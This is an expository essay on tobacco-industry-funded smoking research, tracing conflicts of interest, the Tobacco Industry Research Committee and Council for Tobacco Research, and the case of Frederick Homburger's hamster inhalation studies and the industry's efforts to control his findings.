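# When industry pays for research that turns out to harm it: the case of tobacco-funded smoking science

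## How companies pay for research, and where a conflict of interest arises

Industry-funded research is research that a company pays for, very often to study its own products. Drug makers pay for trials of their drugs, food companies pay for nutrition studies, and cigarette makers have employed scientists for about a century. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, searched a large index of journals and found 8,077 papers with at least one tobacco-company author. The earliest dates from 1922, and 575 appeared in 2021.

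Most of those papers deal with chemistry, toxicology or agriculture, and few people outside the industry have reason to care about them. The difficulty arises when a company-funded scientist finds that the product is worse than the company hoped. The company might publish the finding, change the product, dispute the result, suppress it, or stop funding the research. Outsiders rarely learn which of these happened for most products, but they often can for cigarettes because lawsuits forced the manufacturers' internal documents into a public archive.

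### What a conflict of interest is

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a chapter of National Academies guidance for American medicine, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. This is more neutral than the accusation people tend to hear in the term. For a scientist, the primary interest is getting the evidence right. The secondary interest is usually money, but it can also be promotion, recognition or doing favours for friends. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, and the National Academies do not claim that it corrupts more than the other interests.

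By this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the researcher gives in to it. A toxicologist who takes a cigarette company's grant has one even if they then report that the smoke causes tumours.

Scientists who dislike the term "conflict of interest" often ask critics to judge the work and ignore the money. The National Academies reply that most people who rely on a study cannot judge it, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage has occurred. Outsiders also cannot reliably infer a motive from a long series of small technical choices, some of which the scientist may have made without noticing any influence. This is a decent argument for having rules about money, but only evidence about actual studies can show how often the money changes anything.

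A university that depends on a company's donations also has a conflict of interest, even if none of its scientists receives money personally. In *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025) argue that the conflict comes from the company's aim of maximising profit, whatever it sells, and that the product determines only how much harm follows. This seems right but incomplete, because it puts a study of cigarettes and a study of office chairs in the same category, and a reader still needs to know what was at stake for the funder.

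### Who owns the results

Money reaches scientists by several routes, and the route goes a long way towards settling who controls the findings.

| Route | What the company pays for | Who normally owns the results |
|---|---|---|
| In-house research | Work by its own employees, in its own laboratory or one it controls | The company |
| Contract | A specified piece of work by an outside laboratory | Whoever the contract names, often the company |
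| Grant | A project that an outside scientist has usually proposed | The scientist or the scientist's institution |
| Consultancy | Advice, reviews, reports or testimony | The company, for work it commissions |
| Foundation | Grants or contracts from a separate body that the company finances | Whoever the foundation's terms name, usually as for a grant |

In-house research is the simplest case. *Responsible Conduct in Data Management*, a guide from the US Office of Research Integrity, lists competing claims to data, including a company's claim to everything its staff create within it. A company's laboratory does not have to carry its name. *Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019), a chapter of an Australian reference work on tobacco, reports that Philip Morris secretly acquired a German laboratory called INBIFO in the 1970s.

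When a company funds outside scientists, the main question is whether they have a publication right, meaning their contract lets them publish whatever the result. For US government funding, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) distinguishes grants from contracts. Under a grant, the researchers must carry out the planned work and report on it, while their institution keeps control of the data. Under a contract, the government normally buys a product that the researchers hand over. Companies use the two words more loosely. Some company contracts leave the results with the university and only license the company to use them, while others let the company forbid publication altogether. An outsider therefore has to see the signed terms to know which kind a scientist accepted.

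Funding research through a foundation puts distance between the company and the researchers, and sometimes hides the source of the money. In 2008 it became public that researchers at Weill Cornell Medical College had taken grants through a tobacco-financed body called the Foundation for Lung Cancer: Early Detection, Prevention and Treatment. They had published findings in mainstream medical journals without disclosing the tobacco money, as Freeman and colleagues recount. A foundation of this sort differs from an arm's-length body, which takes industry money but chooses, reviews and publishes research without the industry's control. Their letterheads may not show the difference, so one has to ask who appoints the committee and who can overrule it.

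### Where a funder can act

Ownership matters most at the end of a study, but a funder can influence what the public learns at eight points: the choice of question, the choice of scientist, the design, the analysis, the wording, publication, publicity and the renewal of funding.

Funders can influence research through the questions they choose to pay for, without anyone being dishonest. Tobacco-financed foundations paid for work on air pollution and "sick" buildings, which, according to Freeman and colleagues, helped draw attention away from tobacco. The subjects that company scientists publish on loosely fit this account. Braun and colleagues found that public health and cancer research each made up barely 1% of the subject labels on papers with tobacco-company authors. But cigarette makers have ordinary reasons to employ chemists, so the figure cannot show that anyone was avoiding the health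 questions.

*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes how industry lawyers helped select research projects. The best-known cases are the Special Projects of the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), the cigarette makers' joint research fund, which was called the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) until 1964. CTR chose these studies with the companies' lawyers, outside its normal scientific review.

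A study's design determines what it can find. In 2005 Philip Morris paid for an Israeli study of why young women start smoking. The researchers examined genetics, environment and psychological traits but, as critics pointed out, not tobacco advertising. Even an honest analysis of their data could not have found an effect of advertising.

At the analysis stage, researchers choose how to divide the data they have. The 16 Cities Study measured Americans' exposure to secondhand smoke, the tobacco smoke people breathe when they are not smoking (older papers call it environmental tobacco smoke). *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* reaches different conclusions from that study's tables by separating places by their smoking rules.

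A company can write a report that is published under someone else's name. In the 1980s, the International Advertising Association issued reports against advertising bans under the name of J. J. Boddewyn, but British American Tobacco had secretly written them. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* reconstructs the episode partly from court testimony.

The clearest example of a conflict of interest over publication concerns "light" cigarettes. A former research director at Philip Morris testified in 2016 that the company's own studies, decades earlier, had found that smokers who switched to them compensated by smoking differently, which removed any health benefit. Freeman and colleagues report that the company did not release the findings. *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* (Cummings and Pollay, 2002) supports this testimony, summarising a review of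 company papers in which industry scientists recognised that smokers would take bigger puffs and block the ventilation holes in the filter.

Publicity can help a sponsor by spreading opinions it welcomes. Between 1969 and 1979, at least nine industry-sponsored scientists who visited Australia received substantial press coverage there for views that cast doubt on the evidence against smoking. Newspapers often reported these views uncritically.

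Grant renewal is the least visible of the eight points at which a conflict of interest can arise. Suppose a five-person laboratory depends on a two-year grant and publishes something the funder dislikes. The funder can let the grant run out, without complaint or threat, and give the next one to a laboratory whose methods suit it better. After several rounds, the funded research will tend to favour the funder, even if every scientist reports every result faithfully. This selection is one possible source of the funding effect, the measured tendency of industry-funded studies to favour the funder more often than other studies do. A funding effect by itself cannot show which of the eight points produced it.

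### Suppression and shaping

Some of these cases involve suppression, where a result existed but the public did not get to see it, as with the unreleased "light" cigarette studies. The others involve shaping, where the funder never sought an unwelcome result or somebody presented the evidence misleadingly. The Israeli study is an example of shaping if its critics are right.

Gilmore and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the tobacco industry's covert science, which lawyers controlled so that the companies could hide the findings, and its "distracting" science, which the companies publicised heavily and which dealt with other causes of cancer and heart disease. They add that distracting research can be technically sound, so even the best peer review is no defence against it. Reviewers assess the paper submitted to them and are not asked about studies that the funder declined to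 fund.

Suppressing research is also easier to prove than shaping it, because suppression tends to leave records, such as a report in a file or a memo about what to do with it. A study that nobody commissioned leaves no record unless someone wrote down the reason for not commissioning it. Historians are therefore likely to find a larger share of the suppression than of the shaping, and what they find of either depends on which files they can open.

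### The industry documents and their limits

On 12 May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received an unsolicited box. The sender's name on the return address was "Mr Butts". The box contained internal studies and reports that Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied while working for a law firm that represented the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Glantz gave them to the university's library. Brown & Williamson sued to have them removed and lost, according to the UCSF Library's history of the affair.

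A far larger release followed in 1998, when Minnesota settled a lawsuit against the cigarette makers on terms that opened millions of pages to the public. Later court orders added more. The library put the papers online in 2002. They are now part of a collection of over 26 million documents, which also includes papers from opioid makers, chemical manufacturers and the e-cigarette company Juul, according to Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*.

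Few industries have been as open to inspection as tobacco. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* counts 361 health studies, published up to April 2011, that drew on internal company documents. Tobacco documents were used in 325 of them, and drug company documents in 20. The release of opioid company documents has probably narrowed the gap since. Researchers are still publishing new work based on the tobacco files. A bibliography from the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation lists a July 2026 article on the industry's influence over breast cancer research.

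The archive is an unusual sample, however, because lawyers assembled it to fight lawsuits. Williams's firm had hired him to pick out papers that were "critical" to the company's legal risk, as Cummings and Pollay explain, so the original box consisted largely of material that the company's own lawyers thought dangerous. Minnesota's attorneys then made their own selection. *About the Minnesota Select Set*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency, puts it at about 380,000 pages out of 27 million, or 1.4%. A historian who starts with those pages sees the plaintiffs' best evidence first. Even the wider release consists of what the parties demanded on matters in dispute, so a routine study that worried nobody was less likely to be included.

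A single sentence quoted from a document can also mislead. One company document in the Minnesota case contained a proposal to "have the authors rewrite those sections which appear objectionable", according to trial coverage in the Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper. David Bernick, a defence lawyer, complained that the other side was taking documents out of context. He was paid to argue this, but his point is fair, because the sentence proves only that someone suggested a rewrite, not that any author made one.

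Other gaps in the record hide misconduct. Tobacco companies destroyed documents, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* calls its findings probably conservative. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* reports that the companies have also withheld papers under legal privilege, including drafts of what they told an expert committee on less harmful tobacco products. The same study warns that the written record cannot establish whether the companies' efforts changed the committee's conclusions.

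Some firms barely appear in the internal record. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* names Imperial Tobacco, Japan Tobacco's international arm and Swedish Match as companies that the litigation did not reach. The state-owned China National Tobacco Corporation, which was not among the defendants in Minnesota either, contributed to 2,540 of the 8,077 company papers that Braun and colleagues counted, more than any other firm. Historians' inside knowledge is mostly of how American and British companies behaved in the second half of the twentieth century.

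The archive therefore provides strong evidence that particular things happened, often with names and dates. It can't reliably be used to estimate how often they happened, because dividing the number of suppressed studies in it by the number of all studies wouldn't give a meaningful rate.

### What scientists knew about smoking in 1953

The case these papers document best begins with evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer. Doctors had suspected a link for some time, and the American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey had published on it in 1939. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published large case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Of the 649 men with lung cancer whom Doll and Hill questioned in London hospitals, 2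 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 male patients with other illnesses. The difference between the groups grew with the amount smoked.

Sceptics could still object that the surveys showed only a statistical link, and that some third factor might lead people both to smoke and to fall ill. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported an experiment that weakened this objection. They condensed cigarette smoke into tar and painted it repeatedly on the shaved backs of mice, and 44% of the mice developed skin cancer. The experiment showed, as the surveys could not, that something in the smoke could cause cancer in a living animal, although the doses were heavy and mouse skin differs from human lung tissue.

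The surveys and the mouse experiment together were worse for the cigarette makers than either alone, because the surveys studied their customers and the experiment tested the product itself. Every brand produced tar, so no company could blame the problem on a defect in a rival's cigarettes. Newspapers and magazines reported the mouse results at the end of 1953, and within weeks the leading American makers had agreed to set up the TIRC.

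## 1953 to 1964: cigarette companies set up a joint research fund

### The Plaza Hotel meetings

In December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, sent telegrams to the heads of seven other tobacco companies and a growers' organisation. He wanted the industry to agree on a response to the cancer studies. They met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December, without Liggett, whose managers felt that "the proper procedure is to ignore the whole controversy".

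These details come from *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact*, which the US Department of Justice filed in 2003 in a racketeering lawsuit against the companies. It argues one side of the case, so its commentary deserves less weight, but its account of the founding consists mostly of dates, names and quotations from the companies' own papers.

The executives met again the next day and agreed to follow a programme from Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the United States. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the firm's memo of 15 December records that the executives wanted a campaign entirely in favour of cigarettes. John Hill, the firm's head, had given up smoking for his health about ten years earlier. The historian Allan Brandt writes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill and his staff considered attacking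 the researchers personally, or simply assuring everyone that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both as shortsighted. Hill also distrusted advertising, because the public knows that an advertiser wants to sell something. He wanted the industry to benefit from scientists' reputation for being disinterested.

On 24 December the firm proposed that the companies form a joint committee to sponsor independent research on smoking and health, and announce it nationwide. The executives accepted on 28 December and named the body the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

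In a planning memo from this period, Hill & Knowlton wrote, "There is only one problem -- confidence, and how to establish it". This suggests that the firm would measure success by whether it established confidence. Announcing research can reassure people the same day, even though the research may take years to answer a question. The firm also wrote that it expected scientific doubts to last for some time, so the memo is poor evidence that it privately thought cigarettes caused cancer.

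That December, Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, wrote that cancer research could be only "half an answer" and that public relations would have to supply the rest. He expected one of the hardest problems to be "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop". The following July he became TIRC's full-time chairman.

### The Frank Statement

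On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, an overview critical of the industry, gives an estimated reach of 43 million people. Fourteen companies and associations of growers and warehouses signed the statement. They acknowledged the mouse experiments, said that cancer researchers did not regard them as conclusive, and cited "distinguished authorities" for the view that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. But some of those authorities had said that the theory might have merit and had asked for more research.

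The signatories then promised to put people's health above every other consideration in their business and to "cooperate closely" with those who protected it. They also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would lead the research, advised by a board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette industry.

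TIRC's bylaws were more specific, committing it to aid research "particularly into the alleged relationship between the use of tobacco and lung cancer". At least on paper, the companies had told their fund to study the question that threatened them most, and the members could change this article of the bylaws only by unanimous consent.

Each manufacturer pledged a quarter of a cent for every thousand cigarettes it had made in 1953, and then half that amount more, for a total of only about one cent per 133 packs. TIRC approved a first budget of $1.2 million on 18 January.

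### The board and its director

The companies had planned to hire a scientific director first and let him help choose the advisers. They could not find one, because scientists were reluctant to attach their names to TIRC. So they recruited the Scientific Advisory Board first, hoping that its members would feel more comfortable in a group. Hill searched for and interviewed candidates, the companies' research directors screened them, and a committee of industry lawyers cleared them. Seven of the nine scientists invited accepted. The two who declined both had ties to the government's National Cancer Institute.

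The board first met on 26 April 1954 and elected Clarence Cook Little as its chairman. Little, a geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan, was the scientist of national repute that the companies had promised. He soon became TIRC's part-time scientific director as well.

It is harder to judge whether the companies kept their promise of a disinterested board. Its members were outside scientists who judged the grant applications, but the companies decided who could sit on it. The companies also set the research budget and chose the scientific directors and their staff. In later years, several board members received grants from the fund they advised.

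Little's full-time deputy, Robert Hockett, joined in November 1954. He had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, which the American sugar industry founded in 1943. According to the foundation's 1950 annual report, quoted by Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, its dental research aimed to control tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". Kearns and colleagues suggest that Hockett was well placed to teach the cigarette makers what the sugar companies had learned. This is plausible, but they base it on his career, not on a record of anything he taught them, and Hill & Knowlton had designed TIRC almost a year before he arrived.

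TIRC's offices were in the Empire State Building, one floor below Hill & Knowlton's, and Hill & Knowlton executive Wilson Hoyt served as its secretary. In 1955 Hoyt reported to the members that "the major purposes of the TIRC are Research and Public Relations". The public relations work started first. On 14 April 1954, twelve days before the scientific board first met, TIRC released a booklet presenting the evidence against cigarettes as inconclusive. The booklet went to 176,800 doctors. A newsletter followed in 1957, and by 1962 its circulation was 520,000. According to Hill & Knowlton, it often carried research that suggested other causes of cancer, such as viruses and air pollution, and did not deal with tobacco.

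### What the money paid for

Published totals for the fund's spending range from under $250 million to over $470 million, mainly because they count different things. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a 1996 article in the journal *Science*, reported that the fund had given 1,038 researchers more than $243 million between 1954 and 1994. The fund awarded $19.5 million in 1994 alone, and at that rate its grants would have passed $300 million by about 1997, shortly before it closed. This fits Tobacco Tactics' figure of over $300 million for research.

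The companies paid in considerably more than scientists received. By October 1999 they had put about $473 million into the fund's general account, according to the US Department of Justice, and another $18 million into a separate account for the Special Projects that their lawyers helped choose. The money that didn't reach scientists presumably went to staff, offices, publications and legal costs.

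In 1959 Little listed TIRC's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. The list did not include tobacco. The next year he testified in a smoker's lawsuit that TIRC had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it caused cancer, and that studying it would be a waste of time. He refused to fund animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals. TIRC also did not sponsor epidemiology, the study of disease in human populations.

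The first reason is circular, since research was the only way to get the proof Little was waiting for. The second is fair on its own, and "Mice are not men" was a common reply to the skin-painting experiments, as Newsweek (1963) noted. But doubts about mouse experiments are a reason to fund more studies of people, which TIRC did not do. Together, Little's rules excluded every kind of research that had produced the case against cigarettes.

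Other laboratories had shown that such work was possible. Newsweek reported that by 1963 scientists had identified at least a dozen known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. Many researchers had repeated the skin-painting result, and some had made mice inhale smoke until the cells lining their airways showed precancerous changes.

People in and around the industry could see that little of TIRC's research directly addressed smoking and lung cancer. Tobacco Tactics quotes a 1958 document in which Liggett complained that the board was supporting, "almost without exception", projects not directly related to the subject. Liggett had refused to join TIRC and may have been inclined to criticize it. Covington & Burling, a law firm associated with the industry, had less reason to do so, but in 1963 it described most of the research as "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". Two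 British scientists who visited in 1964 called it fundamental research "of little relevance to present day problems".

Research of this kind fits what Gilmore and colleagues call "distracting" science. Suppose a scientist finds that a virus causes tumours in mice. The result is true and useful, but it also lets the funder say that cancer has many possible causes. The scientist may not know how the funder uses the result. The funder can also announce how many millions it has spent on cancer research, and few newspaper readers will ask how much of that went on testing cigarettes.

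### What company scientists were writing

The companies publicly kept to the position of the Frank Statement, but some of their own scientists, who were reading the same literature as other researchers, came to different conclusions.

| Period | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | Claude Teague, an R.J. Reynolds chemist, reviews 78 papers and concludes that clinical studies "tend to confirm" a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer | The Frank Statement denies that there is any proof |
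| 1957–58 | A British American Tobacco scientist tours American and Canadian laboratories and reports that everyone he met, "with one exception", believes smoking causes lung cancer | George Weissman of Philip Morris says there is "not one shred of conclusive evidence" |
| 1962–63 | Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, calls the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" | R.J. Reynolds tells a schoolteacher that medical science has been unable to establish a direct causal link |

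The public statements in the table's first two rows may have been sincere. Teague thought the animal tests "inconclusive", and Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, later recalled that many executives in 1953 expected the charges to be disproved. Executives may also have disagreed with a chemist or never seen the chemist's report. In the second row, the private and public statements come from different companies.

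The last row is harder to excuse because one company made both statements within about a year. Rodgman also recorded that R.J. Reynolds had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because the data concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent. In 1955 Little, speaking for TIRC, had told a television interviewer that if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, "it would be made public immediately". TIRC was not looking for one, but R.J. Reynolds, which had signed the Frank Statement, was studying such compounds in its own laboratory.

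### The nicotine studies of 1963

British American Tobacco, which owned Brown & Williamson, had meanwhile paid the Battelle research institute in Geneva to study how nicotine acts on the body, in studies known as Project Hippo. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote a memo on what the studies implied for the company. SourceWatch's *Moreover, nicotine is addictive* quotes the memo's best-known line, that the company is "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The line is strong evidence of what a senior officer of the company believed, but weak evidence about nicotine itself, because Yeaman was a lawyer and not a pharmacologist.

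A committee of experts was then preparing a report on smoking for the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health. In a cable on 3 July, Yeaman had described it as "undesirable" to submit the Battelle results to the committee, along with some work by a colleague named Griffith, apparently on a new filter. The companies held the studies back, according to *Act I, Scene 3*, a page from the American documentary series Frontline. Of the promises in the Frank Statement, the companies most clearly broke the one to cooperate with public health officials.

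The effect of this is less certain. Frontline reports that the committee had too little information to decide whether nicotine was addictive, and that no Surgeon General declared it addictive until 1988. The missing studies probably contributed to the delay. But the committee classed smoking as a habit partly because of how the World Health Organization then defined addiction, and a few unpublished reports from a company's contractor might not have changed that. The studies had no bearing on lung cancer, for which the committee had plenty of published evidence.

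Yeaman wrote in 1963 that TIRC was "conceived as a public relations gesture" and had functioned as one, "however undefiled" its scientific board might be. He wanted to replace it with a new, lavishly funded research organisation. SourceWatch interprets this as a plan to give the appearance of concern. It could also mean that Yeaman wanted research TIRC could not provide, and the two motives are compatible.

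### The case for the fund

When Yeaman used the word "undefiled", he conceded much of what the fund's defenders have argued since. Scientists who served on the board over the following decades insisted that nobody pressured them. Manfred Karnovsky, a Harvard biochemist, told Science that he had met no undue pressure in ten years. Peter Vogt, a respected cancer virologist, called the board "as clean a study section as I've ever served on", comparing it favorably with the panels that judge government grants. Grantees had the right to publish, and the fund encouraged them to do so.

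The science the fund supported was often very good. Wolinsky (1985) reports in *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* that the fund claimed to have supported 865 projects at 279 institutions, and that it was among the backers of the immunologist Baruj Benacerraf, who won a Nobel Prize. It shared the cost of some projects with the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society. A spokeswoman for the Cancer Society, which was otherwise very critical of the industry, told Wolinsky that the fund was legitimate and promoting good research.

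Harmon McAllister, the fund's last scientific director, defended it under oath in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. He testified that he chose which grants to fund based on the board's advice and ratings, and that he had never worked for a tobacco company. He was a paid consultant to the dissolved fund by then, but his account of the procedure agrees with what the board members said.

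A defender can add that TIRC had no need to duplicate the epidemiology that government agencies and charities were already funding. Nobody understood how a normal cell turns cancerous, and TIRC might reasonably have expected to learn more from research on that problem than from more experiments that painted mice with tobacco tar.

Some serious people still doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. The most eminent was R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, who argued in the late 1950s that the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. Fisher was also a paid adviser to British cigarette makers, but his objection had logical force regardless.

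But by then the doubters were a minority. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of how scientists reached their verdict, quotes a 1957 study group that included members of the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society. The group found "beyond a reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of the rise in the most common smoking-related type of lung cancer. In 1959 a group of leading epidemiologists and statisticians answered the critics in detail. They agreed that there was more to learn but said this was no reason to withhold judgement.

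The argument about leaving epidemiology to others is stronger, but it fails because the companies did not accept what the others found. TIRC told the public that nobody had established whether cigarettes cause cancer and that only more research could settle the question, yet it declined to fund research that might do so. When Surgeon General Leroy Burney published an assessment of the evidence in 1959, Hill & Knowlton learned of its contents in advance and gave reporters a reply from Little. He objected that the statistical studies lacked experimental support, although he would not fund animal experiments.

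All of this could have happened with honest board members and good grants. A board can choose freely and well among the applications it receives while the programme as a whole avoids one subject. Benacerraf's prize was for work on the immune system and has no bearing on whether cigarettes are safe. The board's independence is good evidence about how it chose between proposals, but much weaker evidence about the limits on that choice. Little's views and the companies that had chosen the board set those limits.

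Wolinsky reports that most of the research money up to 1985 had gone to "issues of smoking and health", while the US Department of Justice argues that virtually none of it went to the immediate questions about cigarettes. Both can be right if "smoking and health" includes any study of a disease that smokers get. The grantees took a narrower view, and in a 1989 survey only one in six said that their research had anything to do with understanding the link between smoking and health. The vast majority believed that smoking caused serious disease. Gladys Kessler, the judge who ruled on the government's lawsuit in 2006, called TIRC "a sophisticated public relations vehicle".

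Joseph Cullen, deputy director of the National Cancer Institute, told Wolinsky that the industry gained even when its grantees found something bad, because research always leads to more research and the companies could keep saying that major questions remained. His argument is a little too broad, since it would make any company that funds research look guilty, but it fits what happened in January 1964. The Surgeon General's committee reported that smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men" and that its effect far outweighed all other factors (Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, *Blowing Smoke*). The industry replied that it was ready to increase its support for health research (Time, 1964).

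On 29 January TIRC's executive committee renamed the fund the Council for Tobacco Research. The amended bylaws kept the old statement of purpose, with its commitment to investigate an "alleged relationship" between tobacco and lung cancer.

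## 1964 to 1980: university scientists who found harm with tobacco money

After 1964 the companies' fund, now called CTR, started paying for some experiments with smoke itself. Robert Hockett, once Little's deputy and by then CTR's research director, told a House subcommittee in October 1978 that CTR's scientific advisers still saw little point in painting tar on mice but wanted animals to inhale fresh smoke, as smokers do. He said CTR had spent "millions of dollars" on the equipment. His testimony is in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Cigarette Smoking and Health Update 1978* (1979).

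By the end of 1977, Hockett said, CTR had approved projects led by 365 scientists, and the work had produced more than 1,500 published papers. He assured the subcommittee that grantees had "complete scientific freedom" in their research and conclusions, and that they alone decided whether to publish.

Gary Friedman, a CTR grantee and epidemiologist at the Kaiser Foundation Research Institute in California, had been "very concerned" that CTR would try to influence his group's results. In *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry*, he told Wolinsky that it never did, and that several of his group's studies had found harmful effects from tobacco.

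But one more survey linking smoking to disease did not hurt the companies much, because many others had already found the same link. An animal that developed cancer after inhaling smoke was a bigger threat. Little had complained that the statistical case lacked experimental support, and in 1978 Hockett still thought that conclusions had to wait for inhalation experiments. A CTR scientist who showed that inhaled smoke caused cancer in animals would supply the evidence the companies said was missing.

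### Freddy Homburger's hamsters

Frederick Homburger was a physician who had worked at Yale, Tufts and the Sloan Kettering cancer institute. In February 1964 he opened a private laboratory, Bio-Research Consultants, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over the years he received about $1 million from the tobacco industry.

Most of the known history comes from SourceWatch's *Freddy Homburger*, a chronology that a group of journalists compiled from the industry documents. Its dates and quotations are useful, but its commentary is openly hostile to the companies, and the journalists marked one claim as doubtful. An anti-smoking foundation helped pay for the site's tobacco pages.

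Homburger worked with Syrian hamsters. Some inbred lines of these animals readily developed cancer of the airways. By 1967 his hamsters were breathing bursts of smoke three times a day. Helmut Wakeham of Philip Morris heard about this and wrote that it sounded "more and more like what we are doing at INBIFO", the German laboratory that his company later secretly bought. So CTR and at least one of its members were studying the same question, but only CTR's scientist was likely to discuss the work at conferences.

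Homburger was less free to do so than Hockett's testimony suggested. According to SourceWatch, his contract gave CTR a right to everything he discovered and required him to keep it confidential. CTR also owned his smoking machines. In March 1973 it wanted to check his reports before he spoke in public, and it complained of "unauthorized disclosures of hitherto secret material".

Hockett's assurance to Congress is consistent with Homburger's contract. Hockett promised freedom to scientists who held grants. He also mentioned that CTR's board considered "proposals for contracts", but he did not promise the same freedom to scientists under contract. A member of Congress who had never seen one of those contracts would have had no reason to ask whether they allowed it.

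#### The dispute over the word "cancer"

In June 1974 Homburger's group presented its results at a symposium. The researchers had exposed 102 hamsters to smoke five days a week, in two-second puffs with fresh air in between, and compared them with 60 hamsters that got no smoke. After 80 to 90 weeks they found "microinvasive carcinomas" in the larynxes of the more susceptible line of hamsters. These are cancers of a lining tissue that have only just broken through into the tissue underneath.

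Pathologists can disagree in good faith about whether growths at that stage are cancer or an overgrowth that might never become cancer. Homburger later recalled in an interview that CTR had judged that the growths in his hamsters were not clear-cut cancers and were not invasive in any case.

Homburger said that when half of his hamsters developed cancer, CTR insisted on redesigning the smoking machine because it did too much damage. In October 1975 Hockett wrote to Arthur Furst, a San Francisco scientist who designed smoking machines, that Homburger handled the animals so poorly that his reports should not be issued.

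A third objection was that the growths were in the wrong organ. Hockett told the subcommittee in 1978 that nobody had produced lung cancer in any animal with whole smoke. His statement did not cover Homburger's animals, which had cancer of the larynx.

These objections have some merit. A machine that injures an animal's throat might cause abnormal growth by itself, and an inbred line chosen for its susceptibility may be a poor guide to how often people get the disease. But R.J. Reynolds examined the smoking machines and found no real difficulties, according to the notes of Homburger's interview, and then said that it could not use the findings. In December 1979, scientists at Liggett reviewed his technique and concluded that the cancers were closely related to human lung cancer.

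Criticising a report is also different from wanting it withheld. If Hockett thought the machine was at fault, he could have published his reasons and let other toxicologists judge them.

#### What reached print

Homburger's findings were still published fairly quickly. In *Homotransplantation of Larynxes of Cigarette Smoke-Exposed Syrian Hamsters*, Homburger, Handler and colleagues (1975) reported carcinoma in 20% of the inbred hamsters after 70 to 100 weeks of daily smoke. They used the disputed word in their first sentence. The same year, Homburger wrote that cigarette smoke was "one of the causes of laryngeal cancer", though heredity affected a hamster's susceptibility.

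CTR even printed two of his abstracts in its annual report for 1975. SourceWatch suspects that he had rewritten them to make his conclusions less striking, but his wording elsewhere at the time was blunt.

Four years later, Bernfeld, Homburger and colleagues (1979) published the fullest results in *Cigarette Smoke Inhalation Studies in Inbred Syrian Golden Hamsters*. They exposed a susceptible strain to smoke from standard research cigarettes for 59 to 80 weeks. The hamsters had two 12-minute sessions a day, with smoke for 27 seconds of each minute, or about 11 minutes of smoke a day. Invasive cancer of the larynx developed in 36.8% of them, or 47.4% counting cancers that had not yet invaded.

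Two other results in that paper bear on CTR's objections. When the researchers halved the concentration of smoke, from 22% to 11%, the number of growths fell in proportion. When they replaced some of the tobacco with Cytrel, a manufactured substitute, the number of cancers fell in proportion to the amount replaced. Smoke from cigarettes made only of Cytrel caused no cancers, although it still left a significant amount of tar in the larynx. If rough handling or a faulty machine had been enough to cause the growths, the hamsters exposed only to Cytrel smoke should have had them too.

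In the summer of 1979, Homburger, Soto and colleagues published another paper with its conclusion in the title, *Carcinoma of the larynx in hamsters exposed to cigarette smoke*. In it they offered the susceptible strain to other pathologists as an animal model of the disease. By then most readers of the technical literature must have known that Homburger thought the growths were cancer.

#### The loss of funding

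Homburger later claimed that CTR had tried to prevent him from publishing. SourceWatch adds that he was "threatened in numerous ways" and eventually lost his funding. It gives few details of the threats, but the documents it lists show repeated attempts to vet his talks. In February 1978, eight months before he told Congress about scientific freedom, Hockett was trying to stop Homburger from giving another presentation without CTR's approval.

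By 1976 Homburger had funding to feed snuff to hamsters, and he found that it did not give them cancer. He looked for public money to continue the smoke experiments, but the American Cancer Society told him in January 1977 that it could not afford them. He then approached the government's National Cancer Institute. By his account, an official there, Gio Gori, told him that political pressure would prevent the institute from comparing brands. A year later Homburger complained to the institute's director that Gori had been afraid of offending legislators from the tobacco states.

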